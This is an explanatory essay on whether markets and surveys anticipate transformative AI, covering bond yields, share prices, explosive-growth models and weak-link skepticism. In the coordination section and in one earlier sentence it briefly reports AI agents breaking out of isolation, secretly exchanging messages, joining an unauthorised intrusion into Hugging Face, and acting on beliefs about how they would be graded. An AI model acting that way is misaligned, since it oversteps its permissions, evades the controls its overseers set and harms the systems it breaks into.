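# Do financial markets and the public anticipate the economic effects of rapid AI progress?

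## What is being predicted, and how prices and surveys reveal expectations

Transformative AI is AI that either causes large, lasting changes in living standards, for instance by doing most of the paid jobs people now do, or endangers human survival. Some AI researchers and economists expect it within years and think growth will then rise far above its historical rate. Other economists expect much more ordinary effects. Economists use surveys and asset prices, mainly bond yields and share prices, to study which of these outcomes investors and the public expect.

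Events in early September 2026 showed how hard this evidence is to interpret. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had just released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, announced the start of the "AGI era". AGI is artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. On Sunday 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Nvidia's shares fell 2% on Tuesday, when trading resumed after a public holiday. Real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation) hardly reacted to Astra, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Standard theory implies that those rates would have jumped if investors had concluded that AI was about to multiply incomes.

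Part of the puzzle is what Huang meant by AGI. In March he defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he left that test out of his September post. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* recounts that in August he told investors the milestone made little sense because AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. He also sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra. Researchers tend to set a stricter standard, requiring AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not arrived by that standard.

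In any case, the share moves are a poor test of what investors believe about AGI, because they were mixed and other news could have affected them. On the day Nvidia fell, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15%. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that investors were in fact responding to Astra by buying the companies that depend most on OpenAI. He said traders sell Nvidia to pay for such purchases. Oil prices were also at a three-month high that day, and traders put the chance of a Federal Reserve rate rise the following week at around 60%, according to TheStreet Pro's *The Post-Earnings ‘Lull’ Continues*. The S&P 500 index lost 0.6%, while an index of chipmakers gained 1.3%.

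### The scale of the disagreement

Doubling times make differences in growth rates easier to grasp. At 2% a year, income doubles in about 35 years. At 10% it doubles in about 7 years, and at 30% in under 3. Over three decades, 2% growth multiplies income by 1.8, 10% by about 17, and 30% by about 2,600. Economists who write about AI often call growth of 30% or more "explosive".

Roytburg reports that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, speak of growth of 5%, 10% or more, which falls in the middle of this range. Even 5% a year would double income in 14 years. By contrast, most groups in a survey that Halperin helped run expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth.

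The abilities of AI in late 2026 make the high forecasts easier to understand. Companies now sell AI agents, systems that take a goal and work through the steps on a computer themselves. Astra scored almost perfectly on several tests, though TechSpot notes that it trailed Anthropic's Claude in other areas. An earlier OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, without authorisation, which would take a skilled human intruder. But when Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an older model than Astra, to move his music playlists from one service to another, it succeeded only after he had supervised it for three hours. One errand with an older model is weak evidence about the limits of AI, but it illustrates why a high test score and a job done from start to finish may have very different economic value.

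### How a price contains a forecast

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The borrower promises specified payments on set dates. The yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by paying today's price and holding the bond until the final payment. Price and yield move in opposite directions because a buyer who pays less for the same payments earns a higher return.

Most bonds pay fixed sums of money, so inflation reduces what those payments will buy. The US Treasury also sells Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose principal rises and falls with the consumer price index. Their yield is a return on top of inflation, which makes it a real interest rate. Tipswatch's *10-year TIPS auction gets real yield of 2.438%* (2026) describes a July 2026 auction of ten-year TIPS that pay 2.375% of principal each year. They sold for about $99.44 per $100 before the inflation adjustment.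 At that price, the yearly payment gives the buyer a return of about 2.39%, and getting back $100 for $99.44 adds roughly 0.05% a year. Together, these give the real yield of 2.438%.

The nominal ten-year Treasury yield was 4.77% on 3 September (Veiga, 2026, *Tech stocks lead a rally on Wall Street as bond yields ease*). The real ten-year yield averaged 2.64% that month (St. Louis Fed, 2026, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*). The difference, a little over two percentage points, is roughly the inflation that investors expected over the decade, plus some compensation for the risk that they were wrong.

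Expectations about AI can affect interest rates by changing how much people want to save. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead by then have none. If enough people hold either expectation, borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate to attract savings. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based a widely read 2023 analysis on this reasoning. The approach is appealing because a single price should respond to the prospect of either an AI boom or an AI catastrophe. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one percentage point to real rates.

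Other things move real rates too. The ten-year real yield had already climbed from 2.04% in May to 2.40% in August, before Astra, and Veiga attributed the sell-off in ordinary Treasury bonds partly to oil prices, which a war between the United States and Iran had pushed up. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) reported that by 6 October the ordinary ten-year yield was around 5.28% and the S&P 500 was at a record. Optimism about AI could produce that combination, but so could fear of inflation together with good profits at a few large companies. In September, Ed Yardeni, who runs a market research firm, asked whether rising yields around the world came from better growth, higher inflation or looming debt crises, and yields alone could not distinguish between these causes.

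A share is a claim on part of a company's future profits, and its price is what investors will pay now for the dividends they expect later. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the dividends expected in each coming year, and r is the yearly return that investors demand, then

price = D₁/(1 + r) + D₂/(1 + r)² + D₃/(1 + r)³ + …

The share price therefore depends on both expected profits and a discount rate, which rises when real interest rates rise, so good news about AI can raise or lower the price. At a discount rate of 5%, a payment of $10 ten years from now is worth $6.14 today. At 10% it is worth $3.86, and investors would have to expect nearly $16 instead of $10 for the share to hold its value. Halperin calls shares "a giant pain in the butt" as a measure of expectations for reasons like this. He adds that even if the technology succeeds, competition could leave AI companies with modest profits, just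 as Uber and Lyft compete away each other's margins.

### What market efficiency claims

A price is only useful as a forecast if people with good information have already traded on it. The efficient market hypothesis claims that they have, so prices already reflect the available information and nobody can reliably profit by trading on it. This happens because investors act in their own interest. Those who think a bond is too expensive sell it, which pushes the price down until it no longer looks too expensive to them.

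Chow and colleagues stress that an efficient price will almost certainly prove wrong in hindsight. The efficient market hypothesis is only that nobody knows in advance whether the price is too high or too low. As an example of how much information a price can contain, they cite the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. After the public announcement, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while shares in producers of radioactive metals stayed flat, although no official had said that the bomb used lithium. The economist Armen Alchian worked out the ingredient from the share prices. However, this example was picked out afterwards, and it concerns a fact that some people already knew, whereas nobody in 2026 knows what growth will be in 2046.

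It is also hard in principle to show that a price is wrong, as the economist Eugene Fama explained in 1970, because doing so requires a theory of what the right price would be. If the market price differs from the theoretical one, investors may have made a mistake or the theory may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the difference alone.

### Why a survey and a price can differ

A survey normally counts each respondent once, while a price weights people by the money they trade. Suppose nine people with $1 each expect growth of 2%, and a tenth person with $91 expects 10%. The average survey answer is 2.8%, but the average weighted by wealth is about 9.3%. Chow and colleagues use this crude picture of prices to answer the worry that only a small elite might gain from AI. They argue that if that elite holds most of the wealth, its wish to spend now rather than save will have the most influence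 on the interest rate.

Prices, however, depend on the money people commit to trades, and wealth is an imperfect guide to that. One reader of the analysis pointed out that traders at Jane Street, a large trading firm whose staff know the arguments about AI well, do not use the firm's money for bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off. A person can therefore be well informed and work with billions of dollars without affecting the thirty-year yield.

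Prices also weight outcomes differently from survey answers. A person who gives explosive growth a 10% chance can report 10% in a survey. As an investor, however, she values an extra dollar less in a boom than in hard times, so the boom gets less than 10% of the weight in what she will pay for a bond. Survey answers may be less carefully considered, because respondents have no money at stake and may never have thought about the question before.

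### Three readings of a price that does not move

Suppose, then, that AI advances and a price fails to move as theory predicts.

Investors may not expect transformation because they have considered the public evidence and think AI will matter about as much as other large technologies. If so, the price reflects that judgment. Chow and colleagues lean toward this explanation. When the thirty-year real rate was 1.6%, they argued that people who expect transformative AI very soon should become less confident on learning that investors disagree. The rate has risen a good deal since then. The Treasury sold thirty-year TIPS at 2.973% in August 2026, according to *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (Enna, 2026). That is still far below the real rates near 10% that Halperin associates with the growth Altman and Amodei talk about.

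Another possibility is that investors expect transformation but this price does not reflect it. A share price may have included the expectation long before the news. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% from a year earlier, so investors already knew that demand for AI chips was strong. This explanation works poorly for real interest rates, because if investors had already traded on the expectation, rates should have been high even if they did not move on the day of the news. If bond investors do expect transformation, the theory that this raises interest rates must be in doubt. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero. In the same model, the equity premium, the extra return that investors expect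 from shares over safe bonds, widens from 6% to over 20%. If that model is close to the truth, a low bond yield is not evidence against transformative AI. But it is only one model, with its own assumptions, and it conflicts with the simpler theory that most of this literature starts from.

The remaining possibility is that investors have overlooked good evidence for transformation. Chow and colleagues estimated that such an error would leave at least $1 trillion in available profit in US Treasury bonds alone, and they doubt that professional investors would miss it. One reader replied that traders' heads "don't contain any probability for transformative AI at all", and that a price cannot aggregate thoughts nobody has had. Another answered that a large enough profit gives people a reason to start thinking about it. The potential profit is evidence against an obvious and lasting error, but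 weaker evidence when the bet may take a decade to pay off or when investors expect to die before they can collect.

Surveys can help separate some of these cases. If investors say they expect 10% growth while real yields stay below 3%, they hold the expectation but bond prices don't reflect it. If they say they expect 2%, there is no hidden expectation of rapid growth. But neither surveys nor bond prices can show whether skeptical investors are right. That requires evidence about AI itself and about how fast an economy can grow when machines do the work.

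## Why AI workers could raise output far faster than past technologies

Looms, tractors and spreadsheets made workers more productive, but people still had to run them, and the number of people grows slowly. An AI worker would not have that limit, because it is an AI system that does a job from start to finish, rather than helping a person do it, and its owner can copy it. Current agents can do this only for some kinds of work, so the case for very fast growth mostly concerns what would happen once such systems could do most jobs.

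### Labour that companies can copy

Each new engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Training an AI system is expensive, but the developer can then run as many copies as the available chips allow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, point out that this spreads the training cost over every copy, and that firms could copy the best system instead of hiring from a population of mixed ability. A copy can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

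A standard formula shows what so much extra labour would do:

output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here K is capital, meaning buildings, machines and other equipment, and L is labour. The exponents match the split of income in rich countries, where about a third goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. If AI workers that are exactly as good as people increase L tenfold while K stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^(2/3), or about 4.6. But each worker has a tenth as much capital, and the wage, which in this formula equals two thirds of output divided by L, falls by 54%. The table compares this with two other cases, setting every starting value to 1.

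| Change | Output | Wage per unit of labour | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the labour | 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| Ten times the capital | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| Ten times both | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the first case the country is much richer, but someone who lives on wages alone is poorer, because they compete with copies that work for less. The gains go to whoever owns the AI workers and the equipment. This would probably not last, because a return 4.6 times as high gives investors a strong reason to build more equipment. Once capital has also grown tenfold, output is ten times its starting level and the wage is back where it began. So the effect on wages depends on how fast companies can build factories and power stations compared with how fast they can add copies.

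### Labour or capital?

The example counts AI workers as labour, but a company gets more of them by buying chips, as it would buy other capital equipment. In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that this combination misleads economists, because the words "labour" and "capital" carry assumptions that would not hold for AGI. By AGI he means chips, software, electricity and perhaps remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including founding and running companies.

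Byrnes argues that adding AGIs would affect an economy the way population growth does. When a country's population grows, it has more workers, but it also has more demand for nearly everything, and goods get cheaper as producers gain experience and scale. Economists used to thinking of machines as capital tend to miss this because they picture equipment that makes existing workers more productive, rather than a new population of workers.

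Some economists agreed with him in the discussion below the post. Jakub Growiec, an economics professor, wrote that his colleagues typically assume AI will always be a tool that people use. He prefers to divide production into physical work and information processing, regardless of whether people or machines do them. Another economist complained that the profession is "brainwashed" into expecting capital to create better opportunities for workers.

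Other readers thought Byrnes was treating a disagreement about technology as an error in economics, since an economist who does not expect AI to start companies has no reason to model AI that does. One reader quoted the economist Tyler Cowen, who had already written that AI is partly an increase in labour, partly in capital and partly in productivity. Byrnes replied that he objects only to people who have never considered AGI possible, not to those who doubt it is coming. His point is a good criticism of anyone who assumes without argument that AI must remain a tool, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is near.

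One reader asked who would buy all this output, since AI systems do not consume. Byrnes replied that spending on ambitious projects is also demand, and gave the example of Jeff Bezos, who puts about $2 billion a year into his rocket company. The reader answered that this works only if the owners expect a profit or do not mind losing the money. That condition matters, but it is not very demanding as long as people have expensive things they want done.

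### When investment produces the workers

Ordinary investment eventually has diminishing returns. With the same workforce, each new machine adds less output than the one before, so growth from investment alone fades. In the table, ten times the capital with the same workforce gives only 2.2 times the output.

If investors can also buy labour, in the form of chips that run AI workers, growth need not fade. Doubling both the ordinary equipment and the AI workers doubles output, however large the economy already is. Let K now stand for all of these machines together, and let A be the yearly output from each dollar's worth of them. Then

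Y = A × K

where Y is output. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a fraction d of its machines wears out each year, it grows at a rate of s × A − d. With s at 20% and A at $0.50, growth is 10% a year before wear. With A at $1.50 it is 30%. The rate stays there without any further improvement in technology. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a similar conclusion about the long run: once computers can do all the work that growth depends on, output rises in proportion to computing power and labour, and the expansion of computing power drives growth.

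How fast such an economy grows depends heavily on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote their review at the research group Epoch AI, made a rough estimate. They started from a guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At 2023 hardware prices, that much computing power cost about $15,000. By comparison, the figures they use for the United States imply that each existing worker has more than $400,000 of capital. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

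cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where s is again the share of output that the economy invests. At 20%, a normal rate for a Western country, the limit comes to about $15,000, so the estimated cost just meets it.

The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the brain does 10^16 calculations a second, which is also a credible estimate, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, the required investment rate would double to 40%, a level that some East Asian countries have reached. The estimate also leaves out robots and the possibility that a rush to buy chips would raise their price. But the price of computing power was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall by 90% in a little over eight years. In this model, halving the cost of an AI worker raises the growth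 rate by about 60%.

Demand might also limit growth. If a country's population and output both double, income per person stays the same. But AI workers would produce for a fixed number of people, who would each need to find uses for ten or a hundred times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder to reach if AI does not speed up research. But they note that a country's richest residents already live as they do with existing technology, and that giving everyone the same living standard would multiply output many times over.

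### When AI also does the research

The growth described so far requires no further improvement in technology. If AI workers also do research, growth can accelerate rather than just stay high, because everyone can use a new idea at once. For example, a better way of running factories can be used in all of them, while each new factory needs its own machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of how much harder new ideas become to find. It implies that doubling research resources eventually raises total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by about 25% (2^0.32). If an economy doubles all its machines, including the AI workers that do research, the machines alone double output and the better technology multiplies it by a further 1.25, bringing it to 2.5 times its original level. The economy then has more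 than twice as much to invest, so the next doubling takes less time.

This holds as long as

β + 0.32 > 1

where β measures how strongly output responds to more machines when technology is fixed. If doubling the machines exactly doubles output, β is 1. The condition still holds for any β above 0.68, which leaves room for considerable diminishing returns. Taken literally, the equations make output infinite at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so the useful part of the result is the acceleration that comes first.

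Supporters of this theory think something similar happened for much of human history, as better technology fed more people and more people had more ideas. This feedback loop ended in rich countries around 1900, when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. AI workers could restart it, because a richer economy can build more of them. The historical evidence is disputed, though, and Erdil and Besiroglu say theories that credit institutions for past growth deserve some weight.

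It is unclear how soon all this could matter, even from the work of one economist. Anton Korinek, who leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, told Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, that fully automating AI research could bring a "growth explosion" in as little as three years. That period starts once AI research is fully automatic, a point nobody has reached. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, the growth theorist Charles Jones and three others (2026) modelled the years to 2030 and found that faster research raised labour productivity by well under 1% even in their most extreme case. They assume that only part of research is automated, so physical work such as running experiments still holds it back. They also leave out some of the ways in which better AI speeds up the research that improves AI further. They call their result a likely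 lower bound.

### How AI workers might outdo people

The discussion so far treats an AI worker as equal to a person. AI is already better at some work, and theoretical physics offers an unusually clean measurement of this. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 research calculations with unpublished answers. One problem adapts a published calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, from five dimensions to four. A physicist who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve it, and the team estimates that other experts would have needed several days without AI.

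GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. The graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. Without internet access it still solved 46, which suggests it has memorised much of the research literature. The problems covered eleven areas, from fluid flow to quantum gravity, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them.

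At $2.33 for roughly a day of expert work, a 250-day working year would cost less than $600. That is far below the $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, although the comparison is rough because their figure is for hardware that lasts several years. The $600 also covers only part of a physicist's job, because the problems all had checkable answers that known techniques could reach. Somebody still had to decide what was worth calculating, and Chandra and colleagues find current agents poor at this. In their experience, agents asked for new research problems dwell on details that physicists find dull, and agents that get stuck are slow to switch to an easier but equally interesting question. These impressions are not measurements, but they are consistent with agents not yet having made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they had solved important open problems in mathematics.

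AI workers could also share skills and knowledge more easily than people can. When a developer improves a model, every copy can have the improvement at once, whereas each new physicist has to learn the subject from the beginning. One copy can also give another its complete working notes, code and intermediate results. People who hand over a project have to summarise, so they fail to pass on much of what they know.

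### Why coordination may matter more than skill

Whether such advantages raise output depends on how well many copies of an AI work together. In the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) distinguish workers' individual skill from their ability to coordinate. They use this distinction to explain why AI has improved so much while the economy has changed so little.

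One example has two tasks, coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. The formula for competence penalises weakness in either task, so a coder alone gets only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both tasks, which gives it a competence of 5. In firms of six, the mixed team produces 13.8 units per person, while a team of only coders produces 5.0. So an AI system can beat the average person on every test of individual ability and still do worse than a well-chosen group of people, because adding more copies of the same model does not make up for its weaknesses.

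Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully become. A larger firm can divide its work more finely, but its members spend more time in meetings and misunderstand each other more often. If c is the workers' average coordination score, the best number of workers in the example is

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

The best firm size is 6 at a score of 0.75, about 43 at 0.96, and 174 at 0.99. Above 1, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size.

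This is why Imas and colleagues expect coordination to change the economy more visibly than skill will. If AI becomes better than every human at both tasks but coordinates no better than the average person, each copy produces more, but the best AI firm still has about seven copies. If coordination passes 1, a single AI firm takes over any large enough market, even when its copies have modest skills, and its cost per unit falls towards zero as it grows.

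Better coordination may affect total output less than it affects firms. In Imas and colleagues' formula, raising the coordination score from 0.78, the human average, to 0.99 increases output per copy by about 85%, which is less than doubling skill would achieve. With a score of 1.05, expanding a firm from a thousand copies to a million adds only about 40% to the output of each. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is somewhat arbitrary, and a different one would change these numbers. A limit on the size of firms also does not limit the size of an industry, because many small firms can serve the same market, as Byrnes told a reader who worried about bureaucracy. The copying argument therefore holds even if AI agents never coordinate better than people.

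So far AI agents coordinate badly. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, and others in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39% to 70% worse. Those tests predate the current models, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In September 2026 Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to agents working together. In July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. They had clearly organised themselves, but they were acting on false beliefs about how their work would be graded, not doing the work they had been given, so their coordination added nothing to output.

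When AI only matches the average person in skill and coordination, the specialists in the model's example all keep their jobs, but their wages fall by 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90, because AI firms produce more and drive down the price of what they sell. Imas therefore expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

### What the growth models find

Economists have combined these mechanisms in many ways, with very different results. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2021) surveys models whose results range from a moderate acceleration to growth rates that rise without limit. In the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 model, growth jumps from 4.3% a year to around 40% once machines take over most jobs.

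Much of the variation comes from what a model assumes about the hardest tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes AI can automate increasingly complex ones over time. If enough tasks always remain too complex for AI, output and wages keep growing at roughly 2% a year, about the pace of the past century. If there are too few very complex tasks, AI eventually does them all. In the most aggressive scenario, this takes five years, output grows much faster, and wages collapse as full automation approaches.

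Wages can fall even if AI never takes over every task. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and new equipment for the remaining human jobs, which raises them. In the first table, likewise, the wage recovered only after capital had caught up with labour. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could leave workers considerably better off, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

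Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds the investment needed to build the AI. In the model, spending on computing power increases the range of tasks AI can do, which raises output, which pays for more computing power. The model also makes rapid investment costly, whereas the simple Y = AK calculation assumes that companies can build chip factories and power stations as fast as they can pay for them. Users choose their own assumptions, so the model is better for comparing scenarios than for judging which is likely.

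The 2026 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues show how much of this could happen within a few years. They cover only cognitive work and leave out advances in robotics. AI makes the economy in 2030 larger than it would otherwise have been by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the middle one and 32% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year, half the 30% threshold for explosive growth. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is then unemployed, and workers' share of national income has fallen from 60% to 45%. Pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, but pay in other jobs, such as construction, is 34% higher. Anthropic's own institute published the paper, which assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

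Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at about even. They warn against much confidence in that estimate because it applies models to conditions far outside those in which economists have tested them. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 analysis they review, put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that explosive growth does not require AI to do everything. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, and people and equipment move to the remaining 10%. Under a plausible assumption about how much the remaining tasks hold back production, output rises 100-fold. Average growth would exceed 30% a year if that happened within about 17 years, but would be less than 10% if it took 50. The result is very sensitive to the share of tasks that AI cannot do. If that share is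 half, output rises only fourfold. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that nobody has good evidence on what the share will be.

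## Why skeptics expect growth to stay near its historical rate

Many economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth accept that AI will keep improving fast. They argue that nearly everything people buy takes many kinds of work, so even if AI makes some of that work almost free, the work it cannot do will limit how much more the economy produces. Economists call a task that limits output in this way a weak link.

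### How much partial automation can add

A simple formula shows how strong the limit can be. Suppose output is the harmonic mean of all tasks, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply:

output = 1 / (s/A + (1 − s)/H)

Here s is the share of tasks that AI does, A is output on each of those tasks, and H is output on each task that people still do. When A and H are both 1, total output is 1. If AI raises A without limit, s/A shrinks to zero and total output approaches H/(1 − s), which is finite unless AI does every task. With H still at 1, unlimited output on half the tasks only doubles the total, and unlimited output on 90% of them multiplies it by ten.

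| Share of tasks AI does | AI output rises tenfold | AI output is unlimited | Unlimited, and workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit | No limit |

The last column matches the fourfold and 100-fold gains in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where people whose tasks AI takes over help with the tasks that remain. If AI does 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, so H also rises tenfold. The same formula can therefore support a skeptical or an optimistic forecast, depending partly on whether displaced workers can do the remaining jobs well, for example whether a former accountant can become a useful nurse or electrician.

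It also depends on how easily one task can stand in for another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The harmonic mean assumes that σ is 0.5. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is a weak link. At 1 or above, unlimited output on a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for the gain when AI output becomes unlimited and nothing else changes:

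new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is now the share of GDP that pays for the tasks AI takes over. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5 an infinite supply of software would make the economy only 2% larger. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. At their preferred σ of 0.3, output rises by a little under a fifth. At 0.75, it more than triples. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, which supports a low value, but that estimate comes from an economy in which machines could not yet do most cognitive work.

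In the calculation for cognitive work, the replaced workers also stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them equally well, income would rise by nearly 50% at a σ of 0.3. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would produce the same increase in about twenty years.

### Why growth can stay steady as automation spreads

The table shows the effect of automating a fixed set of tasks. In practice the set keeps growing, so output growth depends on how fast it expands. In the last column, output equals 1/(1 − s)². If the share of tasks left to people, 1 − s, shrinks by 1% of its current value each year, output grows by about 2% a year. This can continue for centuries as people do less and less of the work.

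Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reach a similar result in a model that also includes investment. In the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers continue to earn about two thirds of national income even as their share of tasks falls towards zero. The reason is an effect that the economist William Baumol described in 1967. When productivity rises fast in one industry, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as happened with agriculture. Spending shifts to industries where productivity rises slowly, and these come to dominate the overall growth rate. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites evidence from US data that uneven innovation across industries has slowed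 productivity growth.

Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. An AI system may generate hypotheses at almost no cost, but if people still have to run the experiments, the experiments limit how fast research advances. In their model, this can prevent the accelerating feedback that explosive growth would need.

Coey (2025) objects that we can infer little from Baumol's effect about how much AI will change people's lives, because aggregate growth could stagnate while AI transforms broad parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. This is a fair warning against treating low growth as proof that little has changed. But it doesn't answer the Baumol argument against a forecast of 30% growth, because that forecast is about aggregate growth.

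Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. The gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improved at least three percentage points a year faster. This account is plausible, but the size of the effect is very uncertain because Jones and Tonetti relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when firms automated each task, a step they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

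They then project the model forward under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be without any acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. They built the model to show how weak links slow growth, but it still allows very fast growth within fifteen years if AI breaks sharply enough with the past.

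### Whether every task is essential

The formulas so far treat all tasks as essential. Restrepo separates work that growth depends on from other work. He calls a task a bottleneck if output can keep rising forever only if the economy does ever more of that task or the task becomes ever more valuable. He lists producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science as likely bottlenecks. He calls other work supplementary, perhaps including crafts, hospitality, design and academic economics. People would miss this work, but the economy could keep growing with a fixed amount of it.

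If he is right, AI has to do all the bottleneck work before growth can take off, but people can keep doing the rest. Workers' share of income then falls towards zero. In Aghion and colleagues' model, by contrast, it stays at about two thirds because the human tasks remain essential.

Restrepo gets this result by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do any job, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing without limit. He describes where such an economy ends up but doesn't say when it would get there. His model is a good argument against the view that a few surviving human jobs must hold back growth forever, but it doesn't address the view that AI will be unable to run a power station or repair a sewer for another forty years.

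### Physical limits on the use of intelligence

AI has improved much faster at knowledge work than at physical work, and many jobs, such as repairing a sewer, require both. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) model an economy with two sectors. The intelligence sector includes any work that someone could do remotely, while the physical sector includes work that requires someone to be present, such as surgery and classroom teaching. In their model, better intelligence makes physical work more efficient, but adds nothing more once people and machines reach their physical limits. For example, a school with perfect teaching materials still needs teachers who can manage a room of children.

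AI is getting cheaper much faster than robots are. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. The price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, or by half every thirteen years, and the decline has slowed. Kording and Marinescu also point out that computers and communications technology added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though the cost of computing fell enormously.

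The size of the limit on output is much less certain than its existence. Nobody has measured how well intelligence can replace physical work, so Kording and Marinescu borrow an elasticity of 0.6 from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing. They choose the weight of physical work in the economy for illustration. With their baseline numbers, unlimited AI would still raise output roughly eighteenfold over an economy with no automation of intelligence. With the heaviest weight on physical work that they try, the gain is about eightfold. Saturation also doesn't determine how quickly the economy could reach the limit. An eighteenfold gain is growth of 3% a year if it takes a century, but 21% a year if it takes fifteen years.

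Intelligence can also replace some physical activity, as when a video call replaces a flight. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, say it is "highly uncertain" how much intellectual and physical work depend on each other.

Better robots would increase the amount of work that machines could do. Older robots mostly repeat one task in one setting, but developers of "physical AI" are trying to build machines that can handle unfamiliar objects and places. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) identifies the jobs that such machines could affect if they work as intended. Most earlier studies of exposure to language models leave out physical work almost entirely, so they understate what AI and robots could do together. But the 2026 estimate is an upper bound, because firms often keep people in a job long after a machine could do it.

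### Energy, experiments and the human touch

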